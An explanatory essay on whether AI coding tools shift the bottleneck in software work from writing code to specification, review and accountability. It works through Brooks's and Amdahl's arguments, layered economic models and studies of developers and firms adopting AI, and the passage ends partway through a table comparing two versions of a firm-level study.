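# Does the bottleneck in software work move from writing code to specification, review and accountability?

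## The steps of software work and the claim that the bottleneck has moved

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do, writing it, checking it and keeping it running. For most of the field's history, people typed nearly every line of code. Since 2022, AI models have written a growing share of it, and many engineers and economists now argue that the bottleneck, the step that limits the output of the whole process, has moved from writing code to specifying what the software must do, checking the result and answering for it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, writes that the hard part "moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it". Some critics reply that writing code never was the bottleneck. Others expect models to take over the remaining steps as well.

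### One change, from idea to operation

A specification is a statement of what software must do, precise enough that someone can check whether the software does it. Suppose an online shop's customers keep phoning to correct a delivery address after they have ordered, and someone at the shop suggests letting them change it themselves on the website. Before anyone can build this, the specification has to cover whether customers can change the address until payment, until packing, or until the courier collects the parcel. It also has to cover what happens if the new address is abroad, where postage and tax differ, and whether the shop should send a warning email in case a thief has got into the account.

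*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes the usual path from there. The team records the task as an issue, an entry in a shared list where developers discuss requirements. Once they agree on what to build, one of them takes it on. The shop's existing code sits in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. To avoid disturbing colleagues, the developer writes the new code on a branch, a separate version of the code, and saves the work in commits, small bundles of related changes that anyone can later undo. When the address page seems to work, the developer opens a pull request, which submits the proposed changes for approval before they join the main version of the program.

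In code review, a person or a machine examines a pull request before the team accepts it. A reviewer might send the work back after noticing that anyone who guesses an order number could redirect a stranger's parcel. Tests are small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the result with the right answer. One test might place an order, mark it as packed, try to change the address and confirm that the site refuses. Many teams run their tests automatically whenever a pull request arrives, so testing and review overlap. Both are forms of verification, which means any check that code meets its specification. The most demanding form is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets a specification written in a formal language.

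If the reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request, which adds its changes to the main version. Customers don't see the changes until the team issues a release, a version of the software made available to users. The next step is operation, in which the team watches for failures and someone gets called at night if the address page stops working. The team adds the faults it finds to the list as new issues. It does the same with mistakes in the specification, such as assuming that the warehouse prints courier labels an hour later than it does.

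Real projects move back and forth between these steps, so the essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (AI as Normal Technology project, 2026) groups them into conceptual layers (deciding, executing and delivering) instead of phases.

### Three generations of AI coding tool

AI tools first helped with typing code and have since spread to the steps before and after it. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used tool of this kind, in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. In the shop's case, Copilot would finish the developer's lines, and the developer would accept or reject each suggestion.

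Interactive agents followed in early 2025. With a tool such as Claude Code or Cursor, the developer describes the address page in ordinary language. The agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while the developer supervises and approves the changes. An autonomous agent takes a task, works alone and returns a pull request. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would a colleague, and the agent works on a remote machine, where it finds and changes the relevant code, tests it and drafts the pull request. Demirer and colleagues call interactive agents sync and autonomous agents async, and they note that the distinction is becoming less clear because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

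Each generation of coding tools changes when a person first has to understand the code. With autocomplete, the programmer does this line by line while writing, but with an autonomous agent, it may not happen until the pull request is finished and a reviewer has to do it.

The models behind these tools have improved quickly. SWE-bench Verified is a standard test of 500 real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The best models solved about a third of them in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later, according to the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. It adds that solving a well-described problem picked for a test is easier than acting on a vague request in a large, undocumented system. In the benchmark, somebody has already described the problem and written the tests, so the score measures the coding step with much of the work before and after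 it already done.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure, the time horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains it as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which a model succeeds about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

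Tasks that call for judgment went less well. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). How far the benchmark figures apply to ordinary work is also disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on in-house use of their models. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam is a commentator arguing a case, and the comparison concerns research work. Still, both the comparison and METR's judgment tasks suggest that models do best where someone has stated the task clearly and a machine can check the answer.

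### Output, pay and accountability

The claim that the bottleneck has moved to specification, review and accountability bundles together three questions that call for different evidence.

The claim that the bottleneck has moved raises three questions. The first is which step would yield more finished software if a firm gave it more capacity. Answering it requires measurements of how work flows through the steps. The second is which skills are scarce and better paid in the labour market, which wages and hiring data can show. The third is who is accountable for a result, meaning which identified person or organisation has the duty to explain it, correct it and bear its consequences. Laws, contracts and company rules decide where that duty lies, so counting pull requests cannot answer this question.

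Writers on the subject often shift between the three. Kohl and Carro (2026), in *When Code Becomes Abundant*, a four-page position paper, hold that AI moves the bottleneck from production to "human discernment". They also call discernment the new scarce resource, and they name "accountability collapse", the erosion of the links between human decisions and what a system does, as the central danger. Their example is an imagined financial firm whose AI rewrites its risk software every week. The firm loses $50 million and cannot trace the decisions that shaped the version that failed. The example illustrates a problem with accountability well, but it doesn't show how fast the firm ships software or what it pays the people who check it.

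Pay also doesn't necessarily show which step limits output. "AI as Normal Technology" cites official American statistics, which for more than two decades have counted programmers, who mostly carry out designs, separately from software engineers, who do more of the deciding and delivering. Programmers earn much less, and their numbers have been shrinking. This supports the view that employers value judgment above typing, but the trend began long before coding agents existed, so it can't show that agents moved the bottleneck. Conversely, every release at a firm could wait for one overworked reviewer who earns no more than anyone else, and the firm could fix the delay by adding a second reviewer.

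Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen relies instead on detailed plans written beforehand and an automated check before each merge, so human review does not limit Chen's output. But Chen is still accountable if the software loses a customer's data.

### Where the bottleneck is supposed to be now

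Osmani, who maintains popular open-source projects, argues that the bottleneck is now review. Review used to keep pace without anyone planning it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph, and people read no faster than before. The constraint is therefore "a person being confident the change is right". Osmani applies this fully to a large organisation with old code and many users, but hardly at all to someone building a prototype alone, for whom a failure does little harm.

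Many practitioners agree that review is the bottleneck. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by the AI code review vendor CodeRabbit, in which 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in software delivery. A month earlier, InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covered a survey that found the main bottleneck in debugging, understanding code and maintenance. It was commissioned by Undo, which sells tools for tracing the causes of faults. In both surveys, the main bottleneck was a problem that the sponsor's product addresses. Both findings may hold for different firms, but asking people what slows them down is weaker evidence than adding capacity at that point and measuring the change in output. Work records are also better evidence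 than surveys. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, draws on a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, and reads it as support for the view that code now arrives faster than developers can read it.

A second group names both specification and verification as the new bottleneck. Kohl and Carro hold this view, as does Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel company Agoda. In InfoQ's summary of his argument, *AI Coding Assistants Haven’t Sped up Delivery* (2026), Stern says that AI tools raised individual output but sped up projects only modestly, because coding was never the real bottleneck. He also says that the bottleneck has shifted to specification and verification. Taken literally, these two claims conflict, because the bottleneck cannot have shifted away from coding if it was never there.

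If coding was the constraint until recently, the first AI tools should have given firms a real gain in finished software, which tailed off once another step became the slowest. If coding was never the constraint, the gain should have been small from the start, and a firm that is disappointed today never had a larger one. The AI as Normal Technology essay takes the second view without reservation. Its main figure comes from a 2019 paper, which found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study.

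### Brooks and the nine-tenths condition

Brooks (1986) is the classic source for the idea that coding is the lesser part of software work, and Stern presents the Agoda argument as a rediscovery of that idea. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in software productivity within a decade. Borrowing a distinction from Aristotle, he divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties lie in the data, relationships and rules that make up a program, whatever language it is written in. Accidental difficulties come from the tools used to produce it, such as awkward programming languages or slow machines. For the shop, deciding what should happen to an address change after packing is an essential difficulty, and expressing that decision in a programming language is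 an accidental one.

Brooks thought that the great advances of the past had all removed accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level languages, which let programmers write in terms closer to their own ideas than to the machine's operations, with raising productivity at least fivefold. But each success left less accidental work to remove. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing it all leaves 1 − *a* of the effort and multiplies productivity by 1/(1 − *a*). Productivity doubles if the share is one half and quadruples if it is three quarters. A gain of more than tenfold requires accidental work to have taken more than nine tenths of the effort, and Brooks doubted that it did.

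The same formula gives a rough estimate of the gain implied by the figures for coding time. If coding takes 9% of a developer's time, making it instantaneous raises output by about a tenth. If it takes 61%, output rises by a factor of about 2.6. Brooks's argument rules out a tenfold gain under those conditions, but it does not rule out a large one, so people who cite him to claim that faster coding hardly matters go further than he did.

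His argument also supports placing the bottleneck in specification more than placing it in review. He thought the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the underlying concept, rather than expressing it and "testing the fidelity of the representation". A reviewer looking for a mistyped condition in the shop's code is therefore doing accidental work, which better tools might remove, while one who asks whether customers should be able to redirect a packed parcel is doing essential work.

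The argument has three weaknesses. Brooks never measured the two shares; he only said he believed that conceptual work now took most of the time. The artificial intelligence he knew was also very different from today's. He thought that rule-based expert systems could do real good by passing the best programmers' experience on to inexperienced ones, but he expected little from speech and image recognition, because the hard thing was "deciding what to say, not saying it". That reasoning applies to a tool that turns decisions into code, but much less clearly to one that proposes the decisions. Finally, the formula assumes that essential work stays the same size when accidental work disappears, which other parts of the same essay give reason to doubt. Brooks held that clients cannot fully specify a modern program before they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended rapid prototypes.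 Faster coding makes more prototypes possible. The shop could try three versions of its address page in a week and find out which rules its customers understand, and in that case faster coding would shorten the specifying too.

### The expectation that models will do the rest

Those who expect models to take over the later steps agree that human work limits output now, but think this is temporary. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools raised commits far more than releases, and according to MIT Sloan, the researchers say better AI will be able to address the bottlenecks. In the paper itself, they are more cautious and say the outcome depends on whether future tools write code that needs less review or can replace people in later steps, and on how widely those tools spread. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations already rely on AI agents to review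 code that those agents wrote.

The AI as Normal Technology essay disputes the expectation. It argues that even if the technical barriers fall, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy, and that accountable people will need time to understand what they are signing for. If so, the duty to answer for software would limit output however capable the models became. But this depends on accountable people taking the time to understand the software they approve. Kun Chen answers for 40 pull requests a day without reading most of the code, and if courts, customers and employers come to accept that arrangement, accountability will stay with people and slow them down very little.

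## How much finished software faster coding can add

Brooks's formula covers the extreme case, in which part of the work disappears altogether. The general version is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Some of a calculation can run on all the processors at once, but the rest has to run in sequence, and that part limits the speed of the whole however many processors the machine has. Applied to software work, the law is

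S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where *p* is coding's share of the work, *s* is the factor by which coding speeds up, and *S* is the resulting factor for the work as a whole.

Suppose the shop's address page takes 100 hours, 30 of them for coding and 70 for everything else. If coding becomes twice as fast, the total falls to 85 hours, and the team finishes 1.18 times as much software in the same time. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the total falls to 73 hours, and the team finishes 1.37 times as much. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, and the team would finish 1.43 times as much, so speeding up coding beyond tenfold adds little. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect from inside Microsoft, where even a tenfold improvement in coding brings only modest gains across the whole process.

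### How much of the work is coding

The result depends on *p*, the share of working time spent coding, and estimates range from 11% to 29%. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about how they had spent their week. Coding took about 11%, slightly less than meetings and other communication, while debugging took 9% and code review 5%. Only 8% of invited developers responded, and the company was in the middle of a security drive that may have crowded out other work. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two industry surveys, by IDC and Atlassian, that both reported 16%. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, 21 developers put the figure at 29%. If coding took no time, output would rise by 12%, 19% and 41% respectively.

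Part of the disagreement is about what counts as coding. The 21 developers also spent 14% of their time debugging and 10% running tests, and agents now do both. Counting these as coding raises *p* to 53% and the ceiling from 1.41 to 2.14. Understanding existing code is harder to classify. *Knowledge Activation* cites an observational study in which 78 professionals spent about 58% of their working time on it. An agent can read the old code before changing it, which would put much of this work in the share that agents speed up, but a person who has to approve the change still needs to understand it.

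Amdahl's law also assumes that the other 70 hours stay the same. METR's screen recordings of experienced developers suggest otherwise, at least for the tools of early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that developers who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time coding and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. At the shop, tenfold faster coding saves 27 hours, but that gain disappears if prompting and checking add 27 hours. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) interprets the mixed results of earlier studies in this way, with gains where checking takes little effort and losses where it takes a lot.

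An objection from the other direction is that surveys taken when coding was slow may understate coding's share of the projects firms choose once it is fast. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more powerful computers tend to run bigger problems instead of running the old ones faster. Firms that can code faster may likewise take on projects they used to avoid, such as rewriting an old system whose behaviour nobody wants to change. If coding makes up 80% of the work on such a project, making it instantaneous would multiply output by five.

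### Weak links

Economists reach a similar limit by asking how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The classic model is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains that Kremer considered products that require many steps, where a failure at any step makes the product worthless, however well the other steps go. The qualities of the steps therefore multiply. If a product has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, about 90% of the products work, but if each succeeds 95% of the time, only about 60% do.

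Charles Jones and other economists have extended this weak-link argument to whole economies and to AI. The central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and total output depends heavily on whichever is scarcest. Fully automating some tasks then brings only a limited gain, because the remaining tasks still need people. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes the labour economist David Autor on a further implication, that cheaper or faster machine steps raise the value of "the remaining human links in the production chain".

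### A model with layers

Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link argument within a single production process. Their model has six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer after the first combines the output of the layer below with effort at that layer, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions.

AI can contribute to this effort by making an hour of a person's work more productive, as autocomplete does, or by producing output itself, which counts only as far as a person has reviewed it. If a developer can review 200 lines an hour and has five hours, an agent that writes 50,000 lines contributes 1,000, and a faster agent contributes no more. Output rises only if the developer finds more time or if better code takes less time to review. In the model, removing review completely is a limiting case in which the layer no longer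 needs a person. Kun Chen, who ships pull requests largely unread, is already close to that case, so the assumption that unreviewed output is worthless describes a common working practice but need not always hold.

Now suppose a tool multiplies the output of one layer by a factor *A*, while human effort at the layers above stays the same. The next layer's output rises by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

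Demirer and colleagues call this factor the pass-through. It is the layer's output after the gain divided by its output before, so a factor of 1.1 means a 10% rise. The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution between the input from below and the effort at that layer. The symbol θ measures how heavily the layer depends on the input from below. For small changes, a 1% increase in that input raises the layer's output by θ%. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten for use in the formula, and it is negative whenever σ is below 1.

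The researchers inferred σ = 0.25 from the effects of autocomplete, which makes ρ = −3. For illustration, assume that θ = 0.5. If the tool multiplies output by ten, A^ρ is 0.001, the bracket is 0.5005, and the next layer produces 1.26 times as much as before. Using 1.26 as the new *A* gives 1.10 for the layer after that. As *A* grows without limit, A^ρ approaches zero, but the bracket still contains the 0.5 for unchanged human effort. The gain one layer up therefore cannot exceed about 26%, and a tenfold improvement nearly reaches that limit.

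| Output multiplied at the layer where the tool enters | Gain one layer up | Two layers up | Three layers up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 times | 21% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 times | 26% | 10% | 5% |
| Without limit | 26% | 10% | 5% |

In each row of the table, the gain shrinks at every layer because each layer adds human effort that has not increased. The gain in final output also depends on where a tool enters. A 30% improvement one layer from the end raises final output by 11%, more than an unlimited supply two layers from the end would. For the shop, a modest tool for getting approved changes safely to customers could be worth more than a far more powerful one for writing code.

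These figures are sensitive to σ. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling one layer up is 100% instead of 26%, and at σ = 1 there is no ceiling. The researchers' own estimate of θ was higher, at about 0.75, which raises the ceiling one layer up from 26% to 59%. But even with that value, an unlimited supply of code would add only about 9% to releases, which are five layers up from lines of code. Interactive agents raised releases by about 20%. This fits the model only if the agents also help at later layers, which is how Demirer and colleagues interpret the result.

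The researchers call their production function "highly stylized" and assume the same σ and θ at every layer. The six layers begin with the first line of code. The researchers suggest that design decisions and feature ideas could form separate layers, but their calculation doesn't include any, so it can't show whether specification limits output more than review does.

On the computing blog muratbuffalo, a reviewer of the paper by Demirer and colleagues objects that software doesn't move along a conveyor belt and that one commit routinely changes fifty files. The reviewer then applies Amdahl's formula, using the rise in commits as the speed-up in coding and the rise in releases as the overall gain. The implied *p*, the share of the work that coding makes up, is about 35% for autocomplete, 32% for interactive agents and 36% once autonomous agents are included, which would limit the total gain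 to about 53%. The reviewer finds the stability of these figures striking and notes that they match what developers usually say about their time. But the match depends on measuring the coding speed-up in commits. Using lines of code instead gives a *p* of about 13% for autocomplete and 19% for interactive agents, so the 53% limit is a weak basis for planning.

### When people can change steps

The layered model and Amdahl's law also make different assumptions about the time that faster coding frees. Suppose three people on a team of ten code, the other seven do everything else, and every piece of software needs both kinds of work in that proportion. Coding then becomes instantaneous. If the three coders can take up the other work, ten people now do what seven did, and output rises by a factor of 1.43, as in Amdahl's law. If they can't, the other seven are as busy as before and output doesn't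 rise.

Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later layers fixed because the model has no simple solution when developers can reallocate their hours. They acknowledge that this is a significant simplification. A case with only two layers, coding and review, gives an idea of how much it matters. With σ still at 0.25 and θ at 0.5, developers start by dividing their hours equally between the two, which is the best split at that point. After a tenfold gain in coding, the best split is about 15% coding and 85% review. Output slightly more than doubles if developers move to the new split, but rises by 26% if their hours stay fixed.

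How close a real firm can get to that doubling depends on who does the next step. Developers usually both write and review code, so they can shift some of their hours from writing to reviewing within a day. They can't as easily take over from the warehouse manager who knows when the courier labels print, or the lawyer who approves a change to customer data. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the whole economy, the two main influences on how severe bottlenecks are are the speed at which labour moves to tasks that machines can't yet do and the elasticity of substitution.

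The estimate of σ has a related weakness. The formula used to interpret the small rise in releases assumes that developers did not change how they spent their time after adopting a tool. The developers in the data were free to do so in the following months, and the rise includes the effect of any changes they made. The fitted values summarise how much of the gain remained under the working habits of the time, and a firm that reorganised its work could do better.

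### When gains jump

A firm can also have AI do several neighbouring steps in a row and have a person check only the final output. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) call this an AI chain in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. If AI does a single step, a worker prompts it and checks the output, repeating this until the output is right. An attempt at a whole chain also needs only one check, but it succeeds only if every step does, so the expected time is the time for that check divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

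Their numerical example has three steps, which for the shop could be writing the address page, fitting it to the warehouse's rules and writing a set of tests:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the page | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Fitting it to the warehouse's rules | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Writing the tests | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the worker considers each step separately, the first two take less time by hand, and only the tests should go to AI. The total is then 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three steps and the worker checks only at the end, an attempt succeeds about 26% of the time. The worker needs nearly four attempts on average, at 4 units each, so the total falls to 15.6. AI is bad at the warehouse rules, but leaving that step to AI still takes less time than interrupting the chain to do it by hand.

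The saving depends on the final check catching mistakes from every earlier step without taking longer than a check of the last step alone. Demirer, Horton and colleagues allow for some extra checking time in longer chains and argue that the mechanism still works if the extra time is small. Whether it is small is disputed for software, since a reviewer who receives the whole address page has more to understand than one who receives only its tests. If each final check took about 9 units instead of 4, the chain would lose its advantage over the step-by-step arrangement.

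The order of the work also matters. In another of their examples, a process has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If these steps alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and costs 28 units. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI can do both in one chain, and the cost drops to about 24. Measuring the share of tasks that AI can do would miss this difference.

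Chains also make the savings from better models uneven. In a two-step version of the example, the researchers raise the AI's quality, measured by its success rate on the easier step. Below 50%, the firm does everything by hand at a cost of 14. Between 50% and about 92%, it gives AI only the easier step, and the cost falls gradually to about 10.3. Above 92%, chaining both steps becomes worthwhile, and the cost falls to 4 as quality approaches 100%. The last eight percentage points save more than the previous 42. A firm that gained little from several generations of models therefore could not conclude that the next one would also bring little.

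Demirer, Horton and colleagues found some of the predicted patterns in data on business processes and occupations. AI tends to do runs of consecutive steps, and it is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. These findings support the idea of chains, but they cover only which steps AI performs, not how much output chains add.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) also find that gains can come in jumps, but for a different reason. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply, as in Kremer's theory, so automating one task leaves more time for the others. Someone with five tasks and a 40-hour week gives each task eight hours. If a machine takes over one, the other four get ten hours each, and in the simplest version of the model their quality rises by a quarter. Because the qualities multiply, total output rises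 by a factor of about 2.4, provided that the machine does its task as well as the worker did. Automating one task therefore changes the benefit of automating the next, and automating several together can be worthwhile even when automating any one of them alone is not. A gain this large is implausible for most software, since two extra hours of review don't always make the review a quarter better. But the model does give a reason to expect that developers who spend less time typing will specify and review software better.

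That expectation assumes that developers can stop coding without getting worse at the rest of their job. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper by the economist Philip Trammell, models the opposite case, in which doing one task keeps a worker productive at related ones. Automating the first few of these related tasks adds little or nothing, because people still do some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks that remain. Automating the rest adds more. An example would be a developer who keeps writing part of the code to stay able to review the agent's work.

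The theories of chains and of layers are compatible. The pass-through formula describes how gains shrink while people keep their places in the process, and a chain removes some of those places. Removing them depends largely on finding a final check that people can trust. Pavlenko and colleagues chose work where such a check is easier to build. Their agents improve data systems against a target that a machine can measure, such as the time a query takes. The agents find a part of the system worth improving, rewrite it, run the tests and try again. Engineers can adjust the goal beforehand and the way the system measures success. The researchers report three times the engineering efficiency of ordinary coding agents, but they still describe review as a mostly open challenge.

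## What happened to output when developers and firms adopted AI

Amdahl's law and the layered model predict that only part of a gain in coding reaches finished software. Two groups of economists used work records to estimate that part. Demirer and colleagues tracked the output of individual developers in GitHub's public repositories, from lines of code to releases. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked the output of several hundred companies, from lines of code to completed tasks. Both groups found that AI increased the amount of code much more than finished work, but only Chen and Stratton measured what happened during code review.

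### Developers on GitHub

To establish when each developer began using AI, Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's confidential subscription and usage records for GitHub Copilot and public traces left by other tools. These traces include CLAUDE.md, a configuration file that Claude Code reads, and pull requests that OpenAI's Codex opens from branches whose names begin with "codex/". About 14,000 of the developers adopted autocomplete in 2022, and the rest adopted agents between February and December 2025.

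The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and who opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Comparing the same person before and after adoption would exaggerate the effect, because people often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy spell. For someone who adopted Claude Code on September 10, 2025, the match would have opened a pull request on September 10, 2024. The researchers used the earlier year because a match from 2025 might have been using AI privately. The estimated effect is the adopter's percentage change minus the match's, measured 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed.

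This method attributes to AI anything else that changed on GitHub between the two years. As a placebo test, the researchers applied it to two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopters of each tool became much more active for a few weeks. In the long run, the estimated rise in commits was 14% for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no effect, and 23% for Docker, which may really make developers more productive. The estimate for interactive agents was 109%, far higher than for either placebo. The 36% estimate for autocomplete is closer to the placebo figures, but field experiments with the same tool had found a gain of about 26%, so most of the estimated rise is probably real.

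| Rise 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

Adding up the columns gives a cumulative rise in commits of about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with all three kinds of tool. The cumulative rise in releases is about 10% with autocomplete and 30% with interactive agents added. Autonomous agents have no separate release figure because they cannot publish releases.

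These percentages are averages over people, so they don't show how much total output grew. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The least active quarter of developers gained most from interactive agents, with 217% more commits, while the most active quarter gained 62%. When the four quarters are weighted by their commits before adoption, total commits rose by roughly 70%, well below the 109% average.

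### From code to releases

The steepest drop in the table, from lines of code to commits, may partly reflect wordier code, since agents tend to write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. Demirer and colleagues accept that this could inflate the figures for lines and files, but a commit, pull request or release counts once however long it is. Even excluding lines and files, the gain from interactive agents falls from 109% for commits to 20% for releases. The drop also appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Developers did not simply split the same work into more commits, because the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

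The release figure matters most for the claim about bottlenecks, but it is also the least reliable. Because the method divides by each developer's earlier average, it leaves out anyone who published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, including people who published their first program with the help of AI. The calculation for commits covers about 17,300 Claude Code adopters, while the one for releases covers only 2,800. The result also differs greatly between tools. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but by only about 1% among users of GitHub's interactive agent and not at all among Codex users.

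Releases may also have grown larger, and the GitHub data can't rule this out. A team that publishes on the first of every month could put twice as many improvements into each release without changing the number of releases.

Even if the drop is real, it doesn't show which step caused it. Demirer and colleagues attribute the lost gain to human effort after coding, but their estimates don't include the time spent on review or any other later step.

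### More apps but no more use

Some releases on GitHub have no users, so the researchers also counted new programs in four online marketplaces. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play fell from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

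Total use of new apps and extensions did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new releases received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, these totals stayed roughly level for Apple and Google apps and kept falling for Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

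The additional apps may be worse, or people may have no more time and attention for new apps than before. The data can't separate these explanations. If attention is the limit, faster review wouldn't increase use either. The researchers also suggest, in a quote published by MIT Sloan, that developers must still "test, polish, and iterate toward market fit". Working out what users want is part of specification, so the app-store data may contain some indirect evidence of a bottleneck there.

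Demirer and colleagues also argue that the figures rule out the main ways in which the extra apps could have benefited consumers. That is too strong, because an app built for a sports club or a family can be very useful to them without reaching ten ratings. The researchers acknowledge that ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of value, and that barely a year of data after agents arrived may be too little to show a rise in use.

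### Firms that adopted coding agents

Companies keep much of their software in private repositories and never offer it in an app store. Chen and Stratton obtained records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The August 4, 2026 version of their paper covers 718 firms, 700,000 workers and about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include commits, pull requests, calendar entries and updates in Jira, which teams use to track tasks. The records also show when each firm began using GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code.

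Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms adopting AI at different times. Suppose one firm introduces agents in March and a similar firm waits until September. Between February and June, monthly pull requests per engineer rise from 10 to 14 at the first firm and from 10 to 11 at the second. The second firm indicates what would have happened at the first without agents, so agents account for three of the four additional pull requests, a rise of 30%. Once the second firm adopts agents, firms that have not yet adopted them replace it in the comparison. The researchers combine such comparisons across all the firms.

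The method works only if early and late adopters would have developed in the same way without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time firms need for security checks, legal approval and small trials varies for reasons that have little to do with their growth. A firm that adopted early as part of a wider reorganisation would violate the assumption.

In the August version, AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat window, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised the three measures by 30%, 20% and 23%, all significant. Neither kind of tool produced a statistically significant rise in finished work. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in operation, and by epics, Jira's name for whole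 projects or features. For agents, they could rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues.

Counting issues would understate progress if each issue had become larger. To check this, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted time did not change after adoption. This is better evidence that issues did not get larger than the GitHub study provides, although it depends on how well the predictions reflect the work involved.

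Code output rose far less at these firms than the 741% measured on GitHub, partly because the two studies average over different people. Chen and Stratton's estimates include engineers who rarely use agents, even though their firms have adopted them. Demirer and colleagues studied only adopters and gave an occasional contributor as much weight as a full-time developer.

### Why the November figures are higher

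Chen and Stratton updated their paper on November 14. Woodruff reports the new results, and *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), an episode of the German podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same numbers of firms and developers.

| | August version | November version, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers or workers | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Work events | about 300 million | 445 million |
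| End of the data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code with agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests with agents | +23% | +35.7% |
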